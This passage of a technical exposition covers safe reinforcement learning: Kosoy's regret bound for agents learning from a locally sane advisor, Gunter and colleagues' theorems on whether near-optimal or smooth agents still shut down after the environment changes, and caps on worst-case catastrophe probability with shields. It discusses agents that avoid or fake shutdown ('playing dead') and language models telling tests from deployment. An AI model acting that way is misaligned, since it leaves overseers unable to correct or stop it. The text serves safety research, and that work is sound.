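Kosoy also proves a theorem about an agent that learns from a locally sane advisor, in the November 2017 essay that introduced dangerous states and local sanity. Such an advisor may be poor at preventing catastrophe, like the one in the valve example who repairs the valve one time in a hundred and ruins the plant half the time. The theorem bounds the agent's regret, and in some problems the bound approaches zero even though the advisor acting alone would almost certainly end in catastrophe.

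Below, α is 1 − γ, so the horizon is 1/α steps, and τ is the mitigation time, which was m in earlier formulas.

### The assumptions and the bound

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes a catastrophe process, the advisor's policy in it, and a rule that determines the current state from the history of actions and observations.
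- The safe part of each process is fixed. Its states, transition probabilities and rewards stay the same while α, δ, τ and the dangerous part vary.
- The agent can observe the reward in uncorrupted states. Formally, if two hypotheses both allow a history and both place it in an uncorrupted state, they assign it the same reward.
- Under each hypothesis, the advisor is locally (ε, δ)-sane at discount factor 1 − α, and the reference policy has mitigation time τ.

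Some policy for the agent then has, whichever hypothesis is true, a regret of at most a constant times

max(δ/α, 1) × (τα)^(1/4) + τδ.

The constant depends on N, ε and the fixed safe parts, and Kosoy doesn't calculate it. Regret is measured against the best policy in the true process, so it doesn't include the harm from accidents that even that policy would suffer.

Kosoy considers the most interesting cases to be those in which δ is much larger than α and τα is much smaller than 1. An agent that stays in danger will then almost certainly have an accident within the horizon, but it has plenty of time to reach safety. In these cases the term τδ is negligible and the regret is of order

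δ τ^(1/4) α^(−3/4) = (δ/α) × (τα)^(1/4).

On the right-hand side, δ/α is the accident rate times the horizon, and τα is the fraction of the horizon that mitigation takes. If staying in danger for a whole horizon would cause ten accidents on average, the bound is below 1 only when the horizon is more than 10,000 times the mitigation time.

Suppose the agent in the plant with the worn valve must learn from an advisor which control repairs it, with δ = 0.001 and τ = 10. With the unknown constant set to 1, the bound is 0.48 at a horizon of 200 steps and 0.33 at 1,000. It then rises, passing 1 at about 4,600 steps and reaching 1.79 at 10,000. For a fixed accident rate, the guarantee eventually becomes uninformative as the horizon grows. The theorem is useful for sequences of problems in which accidents become rarer as the horizon grows.

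### Two processes without accidents

The proof starts from the benign kernels and benign advisors in the definition of local sanity. The agent's hypotheses describe only these, so the agent reasons as if accidents never happen. If one does happen, the agent may observe something that has probability zero under every hypothesis. Bayes' rule is then undefined, and Kosoy allows the agent's beliefs to change arbitrarily.

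From each benign process Kosoy builds two auxiliary ones. Both add an absorbing state with reward 0, which we can call the lost state. The agent goes there whenever it would have moved from a dangerous state to a corrupt one, or from a safe state to an unsafe one. The two differ only in their rewards:

| Process | Dangerous states | Safe states | Lost state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward process | half the original reward | half the original reward | 0 |
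| Timing process | half the original reward | 1 | 0 |

The plant example shows why the proof needs both the reward process and the timing process. In the reward process, working forever earns 0.5 per step and the repaired plant earns 0.45. An agent that never repaired the plant would do better than the reference policy, so a regret bound for this process alone can't guarantee that the agent leaves danger. In the timing process, working still earns 0.5 but the repaired plant earns 1, so an agent with low regret must get to safety quickly.

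The agent treats both versions of each hypothesis as possible, which gives it 2N hypotheses. Each observation has a label that shows which reward rule applies, but the labels differ only after the agent reaches safety. Until then the agent acts identically in both processes, so the time it spends in danger has the same distribution in both.

The benign advisor is sane in both processes, relative to the reference policy. Its actions never lead to the lost state, and the reference policy leads to safety after any of them. In the timing process, the long-run reward is then 1 whichever action the advisor chose. In the reward process, the long-run reward is half the original reward in the safe states. This ranks actions in the same order as the modified reward ½ + ½r from the definition of local sanity.

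### Regret in the auxiliary processes

The next step bounds the loss from a mistake the agent can recover from. Kosoy measures this loss by how fast the reference policy's value changes with γ. The value is the sum of two terms, the reward collected in danger and the discounted value on arrival in safety. The derivative of the first is at most 2τ, and the derivative of the second is at most τ plus a constant for the safe part. The total is at most 3τ plus that constant, which doesn't grow because the safe part is fixed.

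In the plant's timing process, for example, a repair takes ten steps on average, and each step earns 0.45 instead of 1, so at long horizons the derivative is 10 × 0.55 = 5.5, well below the limit of 30.

The agent then follows almost the same procedure as in the 2019 paper, with intervals of T steps and a threshold η for discarding hypotheses. If we ignore N, ε and the number of actions, the bound that Kosoy proved for that procedure has four terms: η, τ/T, √(αT/η) and αT/η². They balance if

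η = (τα)^(1/4) and T = τ/η.

Then αT = η³, and each of the four terms equals η. The regret in both auxiliary processes is therefore of order (τα)^(1/4). The accident rate δ does not appear because these processes have no accidents.

### The time spent in danger

Let X be the number of steps until the agent leaves danger, and let ρ be its regret in the timing process. The agent earns at most ½ per step before it leaves and at most 1 afterwards, so its normalised value is at most ½ + ½E[γ^X]. The reference policy reaches safety after τ steps on average and then earns 1, so its value is at least γ^τ. Subtracting one from the other gives

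1 − E[γ^X] ≤ 2(1 − γ^τ) + 2ρ ≤ 2(τα + ρ).

The left-hand side is the probability that a process which stops with probability α after each step stops before the agent leaves danger. The proof needs the same probability with accidents, which have probability δ per step, in place of stopping. Replacing α with a larger δ multiplies the bound by roughly δ/α, so the probability of an accident before the agent leaves danger is at most of order

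δ(τ + ρ/α).

The first term is the risk during the time that even the reference policy needs. The second is the risk from learning. It makes the final bound large because a small regret at a long horizon can mean many steps in danger. With α = 0.0001, a regret of 0.01 could mean 200 extra steps in danger, since each loses at least half a unit of reward. At an accident rate of 0.001 per step, these add almost 0.2 to the probability of an accident.

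### Back to the true process

The final step reintroduces the accidents. Kernel errors can follow any action in a dangerous state, while errors in the advisor's policy matter only when the agent delegates. Together they are at most a 2δ-perturbation. Proposition A.6, which bounds the distance between two processes over their entire histories, then limits the effect of these errors to a constant times the probability of an accident before the agent leaves danger.

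That proposition assumes that the agent never leaves the safe states once it has reached them. A learning agent might leave them, but the auxiliary processes are built to satisfy the assumption. In them, an agent that would otherwise leave the safe states goes to the lost state, which Kosoy also classes as safe because nothing more can go wrong there.

Kosoy compares the reward process with the original by arguing that replacing the forbidden transitions with the lost state doesn't lower the reference policy's value and can't raise the value of any other policy. This argument assumes that the reference policy is a mitigation policy in the true process. In the plant, that assumption is false if C counts as corrupt, because every repair attempt may end in C. The gap seems easy to close, since the reference policy has an accident with probability at most τδ and so loses at most that much, and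 the bound already contains a term of this order.

With ρ of order (τα)^(1/4), the regret in the true process is at most of order

(τα)^(1/4) + δτ + (δ/α)(τα)^(1/4).

If δ is at least α, this is the theorem. If δ is smaller, we can raise it to α by counting some benign steps as accidents, which is why the theorem takes a maximum.

### The binary tree

Kosoy's example is a search for an unknown string w of n binary digits. The agent starts with an empty string and can add a 0, add a 1 or delete the last digit. Once the string has n digits, choosing 0 or 1 submits it. Submitting w leads to a good absorbing state, and submitting anything else leads to a bad one. Each change to the string also leads to the bad state with probability δ. The reward is 0 in the bad state and 1 everywhere else. The agent observes only its own actions and whether it is in the bad state, so it always knows its current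 string but not w.

The advisor can recognise w but does not search for it systematically. While the string is incomplete, the advisor picks one of the three actions at random. At a wrong complete string, it deletes a digit with probability 1 − δ and submits by mistake with probability δ. At w, it submits with probability ε and otherwise deletes a digit.

Showing that this advisor is locally sane requires both kinds of perturbation. The benign kernel removes the accidents that follow additions and deletions. But a wrong submission leads to the bad state with certainty, and a δ-perturbation can remove only a small part of that probability, so the benign policy has to exclude wrong submissions. The reference policy deletes any wrong digits, completes w and submits it.

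All strings of up to n digits are dangerous states. The good and bad states are both formally safe, and no states are corrupt. Calling the bad state safe is odd, but the agent can't suffer further harm there and observes its reward of 0 correctly. An agent could then "reach safety" by submitting a wrong string, but local sanity rules this out because it requires the reference policy to be optimal in the true process and the advisor's benign actions to preserve long-term value. The modified reward is ½ in the bad state and 1 in the good one.

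Kosoy lets n grow, with α of order n⁻⁶ and δ of order n⁻⁵, and takes τ = n. Strictly, the reference policy needs n + 1 steps from the empty string and up to 2n + 1 from a wrong complete one, but this doesn't affect the order. The theorem bounds the agent's regret by

n⁻⁵ × n^(1/4) × (n⁻⁶)^(−3/4) = n^(−5 + 1/4 + 9/2) = n^(−1/4).

In this example, value is lost only in the bad state, so the regret bound also limits the probability of catastrophe. Because of discounting, the bound could miss catastrophes that come very late, but the probability it misses is at most about 1/n, since a stay in danger ends in an accident after at most about n⁵ steps on average and the horizon is n⁶ steps. The next table sets all unspecified constants to 1.

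| Quantity | Order | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 1/α | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Average steps between accidents, 1/δ | n⁵ | 10²⁰ |
| Probability of catastrophe under the optimal policy | n⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Bound on the agent's probability of catastrophe | n^(−1/4) | 0.1 |
| Probability of catastrophe if the advisor acts alone | approaches 1 | almost 1 |

The advisor fails because there are 2ⁿ complete strings. For n = 30 there are about a billion, while an accident happens after 24 million steps on average. The advisor's random search is equally likely to try any string, so it reaches w before an accident at most about 2 per cent of the time.

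The agent succeeds because it doesn't have to search all these strings. The number of hypotheses N stays fixed as n grows, so the agent starts with a short list of candidates for w. It can complete each candidate and ask the advisor about it. If every string were a candidate, the agent would need about as many visits as there are strings, and no learning method could prevent the accidents along the way.

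Kosoy notes that one can read the example as a version of Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, which takes the actions its overseer would approve of. The string is then a plan, and the advisor decides whether to approve it. In Kosoy's formalism, an approval-directed agent is a special case of an agent that maximises the value of its actions' consequences.

### How strong the guarantee is

The theorem proves that an agent can be much better than its advisor at preventing a catastrophe, even though it learns from that advisor what is safe. Earlier versions of delegative reinforcement learning could not provide this guarantee.

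The numbers, however, are far from practical. Even with all constants set to 1, a bound of 0.1 in the tree requires n = 10,000 and a horizon of 10²⁴ steps. At a billion steps per second, one horizon would take about 32 million years. Halving the bound requires an n 16 times as large, which makes the horizon almost 17 million times as long.

The true constants would probably make this worse. *more precise regret bound for drl* shows explicitly how the bound depends on the number of hypotheses, the mixing time and the quality of the advisor, but it covers only the setting without catastrophes and leaves the extension for later. If the factor from the 2019 bound carried over, it would be about 16 for ε = 0.1, three actions and N = 2, where the auxiliary processes give four hypotheses. To reach a bound of 0.1, n would then have to be roughly 74,000 times larger again.

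Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of example. At n = 10,000, an agent that stayed in danger for the whole horizon would face 10,000 accidents on average, far more than needed to make catastrophe nearly certain. At n = 10, the bound reaches 0.1 when the horizon is 10⁸ mitigation times. If mitigation takes ten steps, this is a horizon of a billion steps and an accident rate of 10⁻⁸ per step.

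But then we don't need the theorem for a simple problem like the plant. An advisor who repairs the valve one time in a hundred takes about 1,000 steps to make the plant safe, and at an accident rate of 10⁻⁸ the risk of ruin is about 1 in 100,000. An agent that always delegated until the plant was safe would have a risk far below the theorem's bound. The guarantee improves on always delegating only if the advisor would take extremely long to reach safety, as in the tree, where an advisor who acts mostly at random must get many choices right in a row.

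The bound is also much weaker than what the agent can achieve in the tree. Suppose the agent visits its N candidates in turn, delegates once at each, and starts again if the advisor has submitted none of them. Each visit takes at most about 2n steps, and the advisor submits w with probability ε each time the agent delegates there, so the search takes at most about 2nN/ε steps on average. With N and ε fixed, the agent's probability of catastrophe is of order n⁻⁴, the same as for the optimal policy. For n = 10, N = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the search takes about 400 steps and the risk is about 0.004, compared with the theorem's bound of 0.56.

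This strategy uses the tree's structure, whereas the theorem covers any problem that meets its assumptions. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the bound comes from the method of proof. The fourth root comes from the general learning procedure, and the proof then allows for the possibility that the agent incurred all its regret while in danger.

The proof also bounds the advisor's mistakes more loosely than necessary. It adds the advisor's error rate at every step in danger, although the advisor can err only when the agent delegates. In the tree, the general procedure delegates on the order of n^(5/4) times, but the proof counts about n^(19/4) steps in danger. Counting the two kinds of error separately would seem to give a final bound of the same order even if the advisor's error rate were about n^(−3/2) instead of n⁻⁵.

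Slow rates are also common in related problems. Kosoy had earlier proved a bound for delegative inverse reinforcement learning in which total regret over n steps grows as n^(2/3), so average regret per step falls as n^(-1/3). *Dimensional regret without resets* reports the same cube-root rate for deterministic environments when the agent can't start over, compared with a square-root rate when it learns in episodes. These environments have no traps, so the slower rate without resets does not depend on catastrophes.

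### More hypotheses, and errors in safe states

A finite list of hypotheses is a severe restriction for an agent that knows little about its environment. Kosoy says that the theorem also yields results for agents with a prior over countably many environments, but omits the details. The usual approach is to keep a finite number of hypotheses that together have almost all the prior probability, and to accept a total loss on the rest. As the horizon grows, the agent can keep more hypotheses.

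This is harder with catastrophes, because the environment changes as α and δ shrink. In the tree, each n has its own target strings, and the prior probability of any one environment may fall as n grows. The regret bound then depends on how fast that probability falls. A prior that favours strings with short descriptions might still give some long targets a reasonable probability, but it can't do so for most of the 2ⁿ strings.

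*Entropic Regret I* begins developing a bound that depends on the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty, instead of the number of hypotheses. Its first result covers only ordinary reinforcement learning in deterministic environments without traps. Extending such results to delegation was still a goal when *dimensional regret without resets* appeared.

Errors in safe states are a more basic obstacle. The proof multiplies the error rate by the time spent in danger, which can be much shorter than the horizon, but a successful agent spends almost the whole horizon in safe states. If each safe step also had an accident probability of δ, the expected number of accidents would be about δ/α, which is much larger than 1 in the cases that interest Kosoy. The same calculation applies if the advisor makes irreversible mistakes at rate δ in safe states and the agent keeps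 delegating there. An agent that soon stopped delegating might still be safe, but proving this would require a limit on the number of delegations in safe states, which the theorem doesn't use.

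## Proving that an agent still reaches its safe states after the model changes

Kosoy's theorem needs an advisor and bounds the agent's regret. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, consider only whether the agent ends up somewhere safe. They ask whether an agent that shuts down in one process still shuts down in a similar one, because developers test AI systems in one environment and deploy them in another. They focus on shutdown because almost any system that seeks power has a reason to avoid being shut down.

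Shutdown is only one example of a safe state. The safe states can be any set that the agent never leaves after entering it, in both processes. The definition therefore excludes errors in safe states, which Kosoy's proof can't handle either.

Gunter and colleagues prove one theorem about every agent whose policy is close to optimal and another about a single known policy that responds smoothly to its input.

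### When every near-optimal policy reaches safety

A policy is ε-optimal if its value is less than ε below the optimal value from every state. A process is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches the safe states within N steps on average, even from the worst starting state. The definition covers agents of any design, as long as they are nearly optimal for a known reward function.

The rewards in such a process must make safety worth reaching. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) notes that an optimal agent resists immediate shutdown whenever continuing to operate is worth more. In an (N, ε)-safe process, any policy that takes more than N steps on average to reach safety must be worth at least ε less than an optimal policy. Gunter and colleagues mention an extreme case from earlier work, in which an agent's rewards are negative until shutdown and zero afterwards.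 This agent shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

The plant with the worn valve isn't (N, ε)-safe for any N if S is the only safe state, because an agent that starts in C never reaches S. We could add C to the safe set. Under the true kernel, the plant would then be (1,000, ε)-safe for every ε, but the ruined plant would count as safe.

A modified plant does qualify. It has no state C, and the worn valve cuts output, so that working in D pays 0.5 instead of 1. Repairing still pays 0.9 and succeeds with probability 0.1, and S still pays 0.9. The best policy is now to repair at every step. A policy that repairs with probability p and otherwise works needs 10/p steps on average to reach S, and its loss in normalised value is

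0.4(1 − γ)(1 − p) / (1 − γ + 0.1γp).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the loss stays below ε only if p is above 0.391. The slowest ε-optimal policies therefore take about 25.6 steps to reach S, and the modified plant is (26, 0.05)-safe. With γ = 0.9999, p only has to exceed about 0.007, and they can take 1,440 steps. Delay adds less to the loss when the horizon is long, so the same ε gives a weaker guarantee.

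### The bisimulation metric

To measure how similar two processes are, Gunter and colleagues use the bisimulation metric, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced in 2004 for comparing states within one process. Two states are close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [(1 − γ) |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a))].

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn the first distribution into the second. The distance between next states is d itself, so d appears on both sides of the equation. As with the Bellman equation, repeated substitution converges to a unique solution. Other weights on rewards and transitions are possible, but with these two the metric has the same scale as normalised value.

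The formula also works if s belongs to one process and t to another. The distance between two processes is the largest distance from any state in either process to the closest state in the other. The processes can have different numbers of states. If the only change is that one state splits into two identical copies, the distance is zero.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proves that the optimal values of two states in different processes differ by at most the distance between the states under its metric. It also bounds this distance by total variation. For two kernels with the same states and rewards, this gives the simulation lemma's linear bound in normalised value. Keeping a factor that the proof drops gives the sharper coupling bound.

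The bisimulation distance can be much smaller than this bound. Suppose a repair succeeds with probability 0.099 in the modified plant, down from 0.1. The total-variation distance is 0.001, and with γ = 0.99 the coupling bound is 0.090. The bisimulation distance is 0.0036, because D and S are only 0.4 apart and repairs still succeed fairly soon.

### The stability theorem

Gunter and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.7 that if a process is (N, ε)-safe, then there is some δ between 0 and 1 such that every process within δ of it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that the new process's safe set is isolated. A safe set is isolated if every state outside it is more than √δ away from every state inside it. Choosing a smaller δ can preserve almost all of ε and make the increase in N as small as desired.

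The proof first uses the slack in ε. When a policy that is ε/2-optimal in the new process is applied in the old one, both its value and the optimal value change slightly. If these two changes add up to at most ε/2, the policy is ε-optimal in the old process, so it reaches safety there within N steps on average. Without the slack, a policy that barely qualified as near-optimal in the new process might not qualify in the old one, and the assumption about the old process would not apply to it.

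This step works because δ is small enough that the states of the two processes can be matched and the matched transition probabilities are nearly equal. The simulation lemma then limits the change in every policy's value. The bisimulation metric alone doesn't justify the step, because it bounds differences between optimal values but not, in general, between the values of an arbitrary policy (*MICo*, 2021). *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) gives a bound for transferring any policy between processes, but it multiplies the policy's original loss by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 199 for γ = 0.99.

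Next, the proof bounds the expected time to safety. If unmatched states are at least √δ apart and the probability moves an average distance of about δ, then at most about √δ of the probability can move between them. The transition probabilities among the unsafe states therefore change little. The expected time to safety is a sum of powers of the matrix of these probabilities, so it changes by less than one step if δ is small enough.

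The theorem doesn't give a value for δ, but for kernels with matched states, a short calculation shows roughly what it requires. If each row changes by at most η in total variation, the expected time rises from at most N to at most N/(1 − ηN), as long as ηN is below 1. Keeping η ≤ 1/[N(N + 1)] is therefore enough to stay within N + 1 steps. This limit is about 0.0014 for N = 26 and 0.0000005 for N = 1,440. In the modified plant with γ = 0.99, lowering the success probability to 0.099 raises the longest average time for 0.05-optimal policies only from 25.6 to 25.7 steps. The theorem's conclusion covers only the 0.025-optimal policies, which need at most 17.4 steps.

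The theorem doesn't cover catastrophes from which the agent can't return, such as the accident in the original plant. Suppose we restore the 0.001 probability of moving from D to C. The new process then includes C, which has a value of 0, while every state of the modified plant has an optimal value of 0.9. C is therefore at least 0.9 away from every old state, so the distance between the two processes is also at least 0.9, however unlikely the accident is. If the old process already contained C, it wouldn't be (N, ε)-safe, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

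*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes another change that can look small, in which someone adds a single valuable resource that the agent can reach only through a catastrophic region. The optimal policy may then lead into that region. The theorem doesn't apply here either if the resource is far more valuable than anything in the old process.

### Playing dead

Without isolation, an arbitrarily small change can destroy the guarantee. In Gunter and colleagues' counterexample, the old process has a shutdown state with reward 0. The new process also has a near-copy of it, in which one action gives a reward of δ and, with probability δ, returns the agent to a state where it can get more reward. Every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the near-copy. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to behaviour observed in digital organisms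 in evolution experiments.

The distance between the near-copy and shutdown is at most δ/(1 − γ + γδ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.000001, this bound is about 0.0001. An agent that keeps choosing the escape action stays in the near-copy for a million steps on average and then goes back to work. It never shuts down permanently, so the expected time to shutdown is infinite. In the plant, the near-copy would be a repair that lasts a million steps on average and then fails.

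The metric misses the difference because it discounts the future. At a horizon of 100 steps, an event a million steps away hardly affects any value. The expected time to shutdown is not discounted, so a tiny error can change it completely.

In this example, no policy can reach shutdown, so the failure comes from the environment and doesn't require a deceptive agent. If the route to shutdown stays open and there is also a second route to the near-copy, an optimal agent chooses the near-copy because it is worth slightly more than shutdown. An ε-optimal agent could choose either, but the definition requires every ε-optimal policy to reach safety, so the process still isn't (N, ε)-safe.

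Isolation rules out both versions, because if shutdown and its near-copy are each within δ of the old shutdown state, they are within 2δ of each other, which is less than √δ when δ is below 1/4. The theorem also assumes, without stating it, that the two safe sets correspond. An empty set counts as isolated, so a new process with the near-copy but no shutdown state would satisfy the stated conditions.

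Isolation is a strong assumption, because verifying it requires knowing the new process well enough to rule out every state that merely resembles shutdown. The distance between the two processes doesn't provide this information.

### One known policy with slightly different inputs

In the second theorem, the policy is fixed and doesn't need to be optimal for any reward. Gunter and colleagues' main example is a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A state consists of an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the model's input inside the network) and facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the tokens, and the policy is the network's probability for each token. The kernel determines what input the model receives next.

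Inputs with similar meanings have nearby embeddings. If the inputs in deployment differ slightly from those in testing, the states shift a little, and the kernel may change too. The policy must be smooth, which means that shifting a state by a small distance x changes the action probabilities by at most bx in total, for some constant b. The size of the whole change is

‖δM‖ = ½ n b Σ |δs| + Σ |δP(s′ | s, a)|,

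where n is the number of states. The first sum adds up the shifts of all states, and the second adds up the absolute changes in all transition probabilities.

Let p be the probability that the agent eventually reaches the safe set, for a fixed distribution of starting states. Theorem 6.5 states that small changes to the model can make p jump up but not down.

A small change in the kernel can make p jump up. Under the plant's nominal kernel, an agent that always works never reaches S, so p = 0. If working had a one-in-a-billion chance of fixing the valve, the agent would eventually reach S and p would be 1. But p cannot jump down, because a small enough change keeps every existing path to S possible and makes it only slightly less likely. Playing dead doesn't contradict this, since redirecting a transition away from shutdown is a large change in this distance, no matter how similar the two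 destinations are.

### How fast the probability of safety can fall

The theorem also limits how fast p can fall. Call a run undecided while it hasn't reached safety but still can. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the undecided states. Roughly, λ is the fraction of undecided runs that are still undecided one step later, once many steps have passed. For small enough changes,

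fall in p < k × 1/(1 − λ) × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)] × ‖δM‖,

where k is the number of safe states. With one safe state, the factor in front of ‖δM‖ is 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99. To guarantee that p falls by no more than 0.01, the transition probabilities may change by a total of about 0.00009 in the first case and 0.000001 in the second. If the whole change is in one row, its total-variation distance is half as large.

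For the policy of always repairing the valve, λ is 0.9. The true kernel changes each of the two rows for D by a total of 0.002, so ‖δM‖ is 0.004. Even if this is small enough for the theorem to apply, the bound allows p to fall by as much as 0.44, while the actual fall is 0.0099.

In the proof, p is a sum over the number of steps a run stays undecided before it reaches safety. A change in the kernel affects the final step, which gives one factor of 1/(1 − λ), and all the earlier steps, which gives the square of that factor. The proof replaces matrices with their largest eigenvalue, which isn't valid for every matrix. For example, if a process passes through 20 undecided states in a fixed order, λ is 0 even though a run takes 20 steps.

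The conclusion still holds, and the bound can be tightened considerably. A change in one state's row matters only when the agent is in that state, and it visits any one undecided state at most 1/(1 − λ) times on average. The fall in p is therefore at most ½/(1 − λ) times the total change in the transition probabilities under the agent's policy. This factor is 5 for λ = 0.9 and 50 for λ = 0.99. In the plant, only the row for repairing matters, and the bound becomes 5 × 0.002 = 0.01, almost exactly the actual fall in p.

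If many rows change at once, counting steps is better, as in the earlier bound on the risk of an accident. When each row under the policy changes by at most η in total variation, p falls by at most η times the average number of steps a run stays undecided. This holds for any η.

The difference is large when there are many states. With 1,000 states, b = 1, λ = 0.9 and every state shifting by the same distance x, the theorem limits the fall to 0.01 only if x is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If runs last ten steps on average, counting steps allows x to be as large as 0.002. Much of the theorem's strictness therefore comes from how it adds up errors.

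### Limits of the two theorems

Gunter and colleagues say the permitted changes may be too small for any reasonable control scheme to achieve. They also note that the bisimulation metric takes a lot of computation. For two processes with 1,000 states each, the worst-case formula gives about 10¹⁶ operations per action in each round of the calculation. The second theorem avoids this computation. Developers can instead run a model many times in a closed test environment, record how often and how quickly it shuts down, and calculate b from the network.

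The definition can also count a process as safe even if the agent never chooses to shut down. Any process is (N, ε)-safe for every ε if each step has a 1/N probability of leading to shutdown. With N = 10,000, adding this probability changes each row of the kernel by only 0.0001. A strict limit on N removes most of the problem, since N = 26 would require a shutdown probability of almost 4 per cent at each step.

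An agent may also resist for a while and shut down later, possibly after doing harm. Gunter and colleagues suggest a narrower safe set, such as the states in which the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment. But an agent that misses the deadline can never reach this set, so the process can't be (N, ε)-safe. The second theorem can still apply with a deadline, because it uses only the probability of reaching the safe set.

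Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets a stricter standard. An agent whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe should shut down when someone asks it to, and shouldn't try to prevent such requests. In all other respects it should pursue its goals competently. Gunter and colleagues' definition doesn't mention requests, so an agent could ignore all of them and still count as safe if it eventually shut down for its own reasons. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a stronger condition by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, under which the agent always obeys a shutdown command and makes sure it receives one when continuing would do more harm than good.

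Thorstad also criticises an earlier theorem by Krakovna and Janos Kramar, on which Gunter and colleagues build. The earlier theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, whatever that function implies in new states. Thorstad objects that trained systems recognise what new situations have in common with old ones. This criticism doesn't affect the theorem about smooth policies, which assumes that similar inputs lead to similar behaviour. The theorem about near-optimal policies, however, requires a known reward function, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that learned a different goal from the one its developers intended.

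The smoothness assumption becomes less useful for language models as they improve, because more capable models are better at distinguishing tests from real use. The embeddings of the two kinds of input then move further apart, which weakens the bound. Developers can at least measure whether this distance is growing.

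## Capping the worst-case probability of catastrophe

Gunter and colleagues' second theorem limits how far the probability of reaching safety can fall for a policy that somebody has already chosen. A planner can also use a limit of this kind to choose the policy. It sets a cap p on the probability of catastrophe and solves

max over policies π of v(π), subject to: Pr(the agent ever enters a catastrophic state) ≤ p for every kernel P in 𝒫.

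Here 𝒫 is again the uncertainty set. The value v(π) can be the worst-case value or the value under the true kernel, which an agent can learn by acting.

### Why a cap and not a penalty

In the plant with the worn valve, working forever is certain to end in ruin, but it is still the best policy under the true kernel when γ = 0.99 because the ruin usually comes too late to affect the value much. The cap applies to the undiscounted probability of ruin, so a late ruin counts as much as an early one.

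Another option is to penalize catastrophe in the reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −0.23 per step in C is enough to make repairing better than working. With γ = 0.9, the reward has to be about −23 per step. Choosing the penalty therefore requires knowing the horizon and the accident rate, whereas a cap sets the acceptable risk directly.

When the kernel is known, some penalty weight on the constraint gives the best feasible value under mild conditions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that there may be no such weight when the kernel is uncertain. In their example, an agent earns its main reward in one state but must also collect a minimum amount of a second reward in another. One action keeps the agent where it is, and the other moves it with an uncertain probability.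 The worst kernel for the main reward moves the agent often, while the worst kernel for the constraint moves it rarely.

Suppose γ = 0.5, the probability of moving is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the second reward must have a normalised value of at least 0.05. The best feasible memoryless policy chooses the moving action 42 per cent of the time and guarantees 0.864. But whatever the Lagrange multiplier, a memoryless policy that maximises the Lagrangian chooses this action either always or never, apart from ties between the two. Never choosing it breaks the constraint, and always choosing it guarantees only 0.727. Excluding memory is part of the problem, since an agent that tosses a coin once, at the start, to decide between always and never can guarantee 0.877. Ma and colleagues also note that their result doesn't rule out Lagrangian methods converging to the best policy.

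A cap has its own weakness, because it does not penalize risk below p. If more risk brings more reward, the agent takes as much as the cap allows.

### The worst-case probability of reaching a catastrophe

Let u(s) be the lowest worst-case probability of catastrophe that any policy can achieve from state s. If the rows of the kernel vary independently, as in a rectangular set, u satisfies

u(s) = 1 if s is catastrophic, and otherwise u(s) = minₐ max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) u(s′).

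This is the robust Bellman equation without rewards or discounting. It can have more than one solution because there is no discounting. In the plant, the safe state S leads only to itself, so the equation for S reduces to u(S) = u(S), which any number satisfies. The correct solution is the smallest one, which gives u(S) = 0.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) studies the case of a known kernel and points out that a planner underestimates the risk if it stops the calculation early. This is because repeated substitution, starting from 0 in all states that aren't catastrophic, approaches the solution from below. The paper therefore uses algorithms that produce an upper bound β, which exceeds u by no more than a chosen amount and doesn't increase in any state when substituted into the right-hand side.

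### A cap of 0.02 for the plant

Suppose the planner knows that accidents happen only in the dangerous state D, at an unknown rate of at most δ. An agent that always works ends in C with probability one for any positive accident rate. For an agent that always repairs, the worst-case probability satisfies

u(D) = δ + (1 − δ) × 0.9 × u(D), so u(D) = δ / (0.1 + 0.9δ).

The worst-case probability of catastrophe is at most 0.02 if δ is at most 0.002/0.982, or about 0.00204. At the true rate of 0.001, the risk is 0.0099, about half the cap. If the set is instead a total-variation ball around the nominal row for D, the limit on δ is exactly 0.002, because all the probability shifted to catastrophe can then come from successful repairs.

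A shield is a filter between the agent and the environment, blocking any action that would break the cap. A shield that must allow the same actions every time the plant is in D has to block working there. It can allow repairing as long as δ is at most 0.00204, but above that rate no policy meets the cap.

A filter that checks one step at a time would miss the danger. Working and repairing both lead to C with probability 0.001 at the next step, far below 0.02, so both would pass at every step and the agent could work until the plant was ruined. A more careful filter might ask what happens if the agent works once and then always repairs. The total risk is

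0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0109,

which is also below the cap. But after working, the plant is still in D, and the same check passes again. To catch this, the filter has to remember how much risk the agent has already taken.

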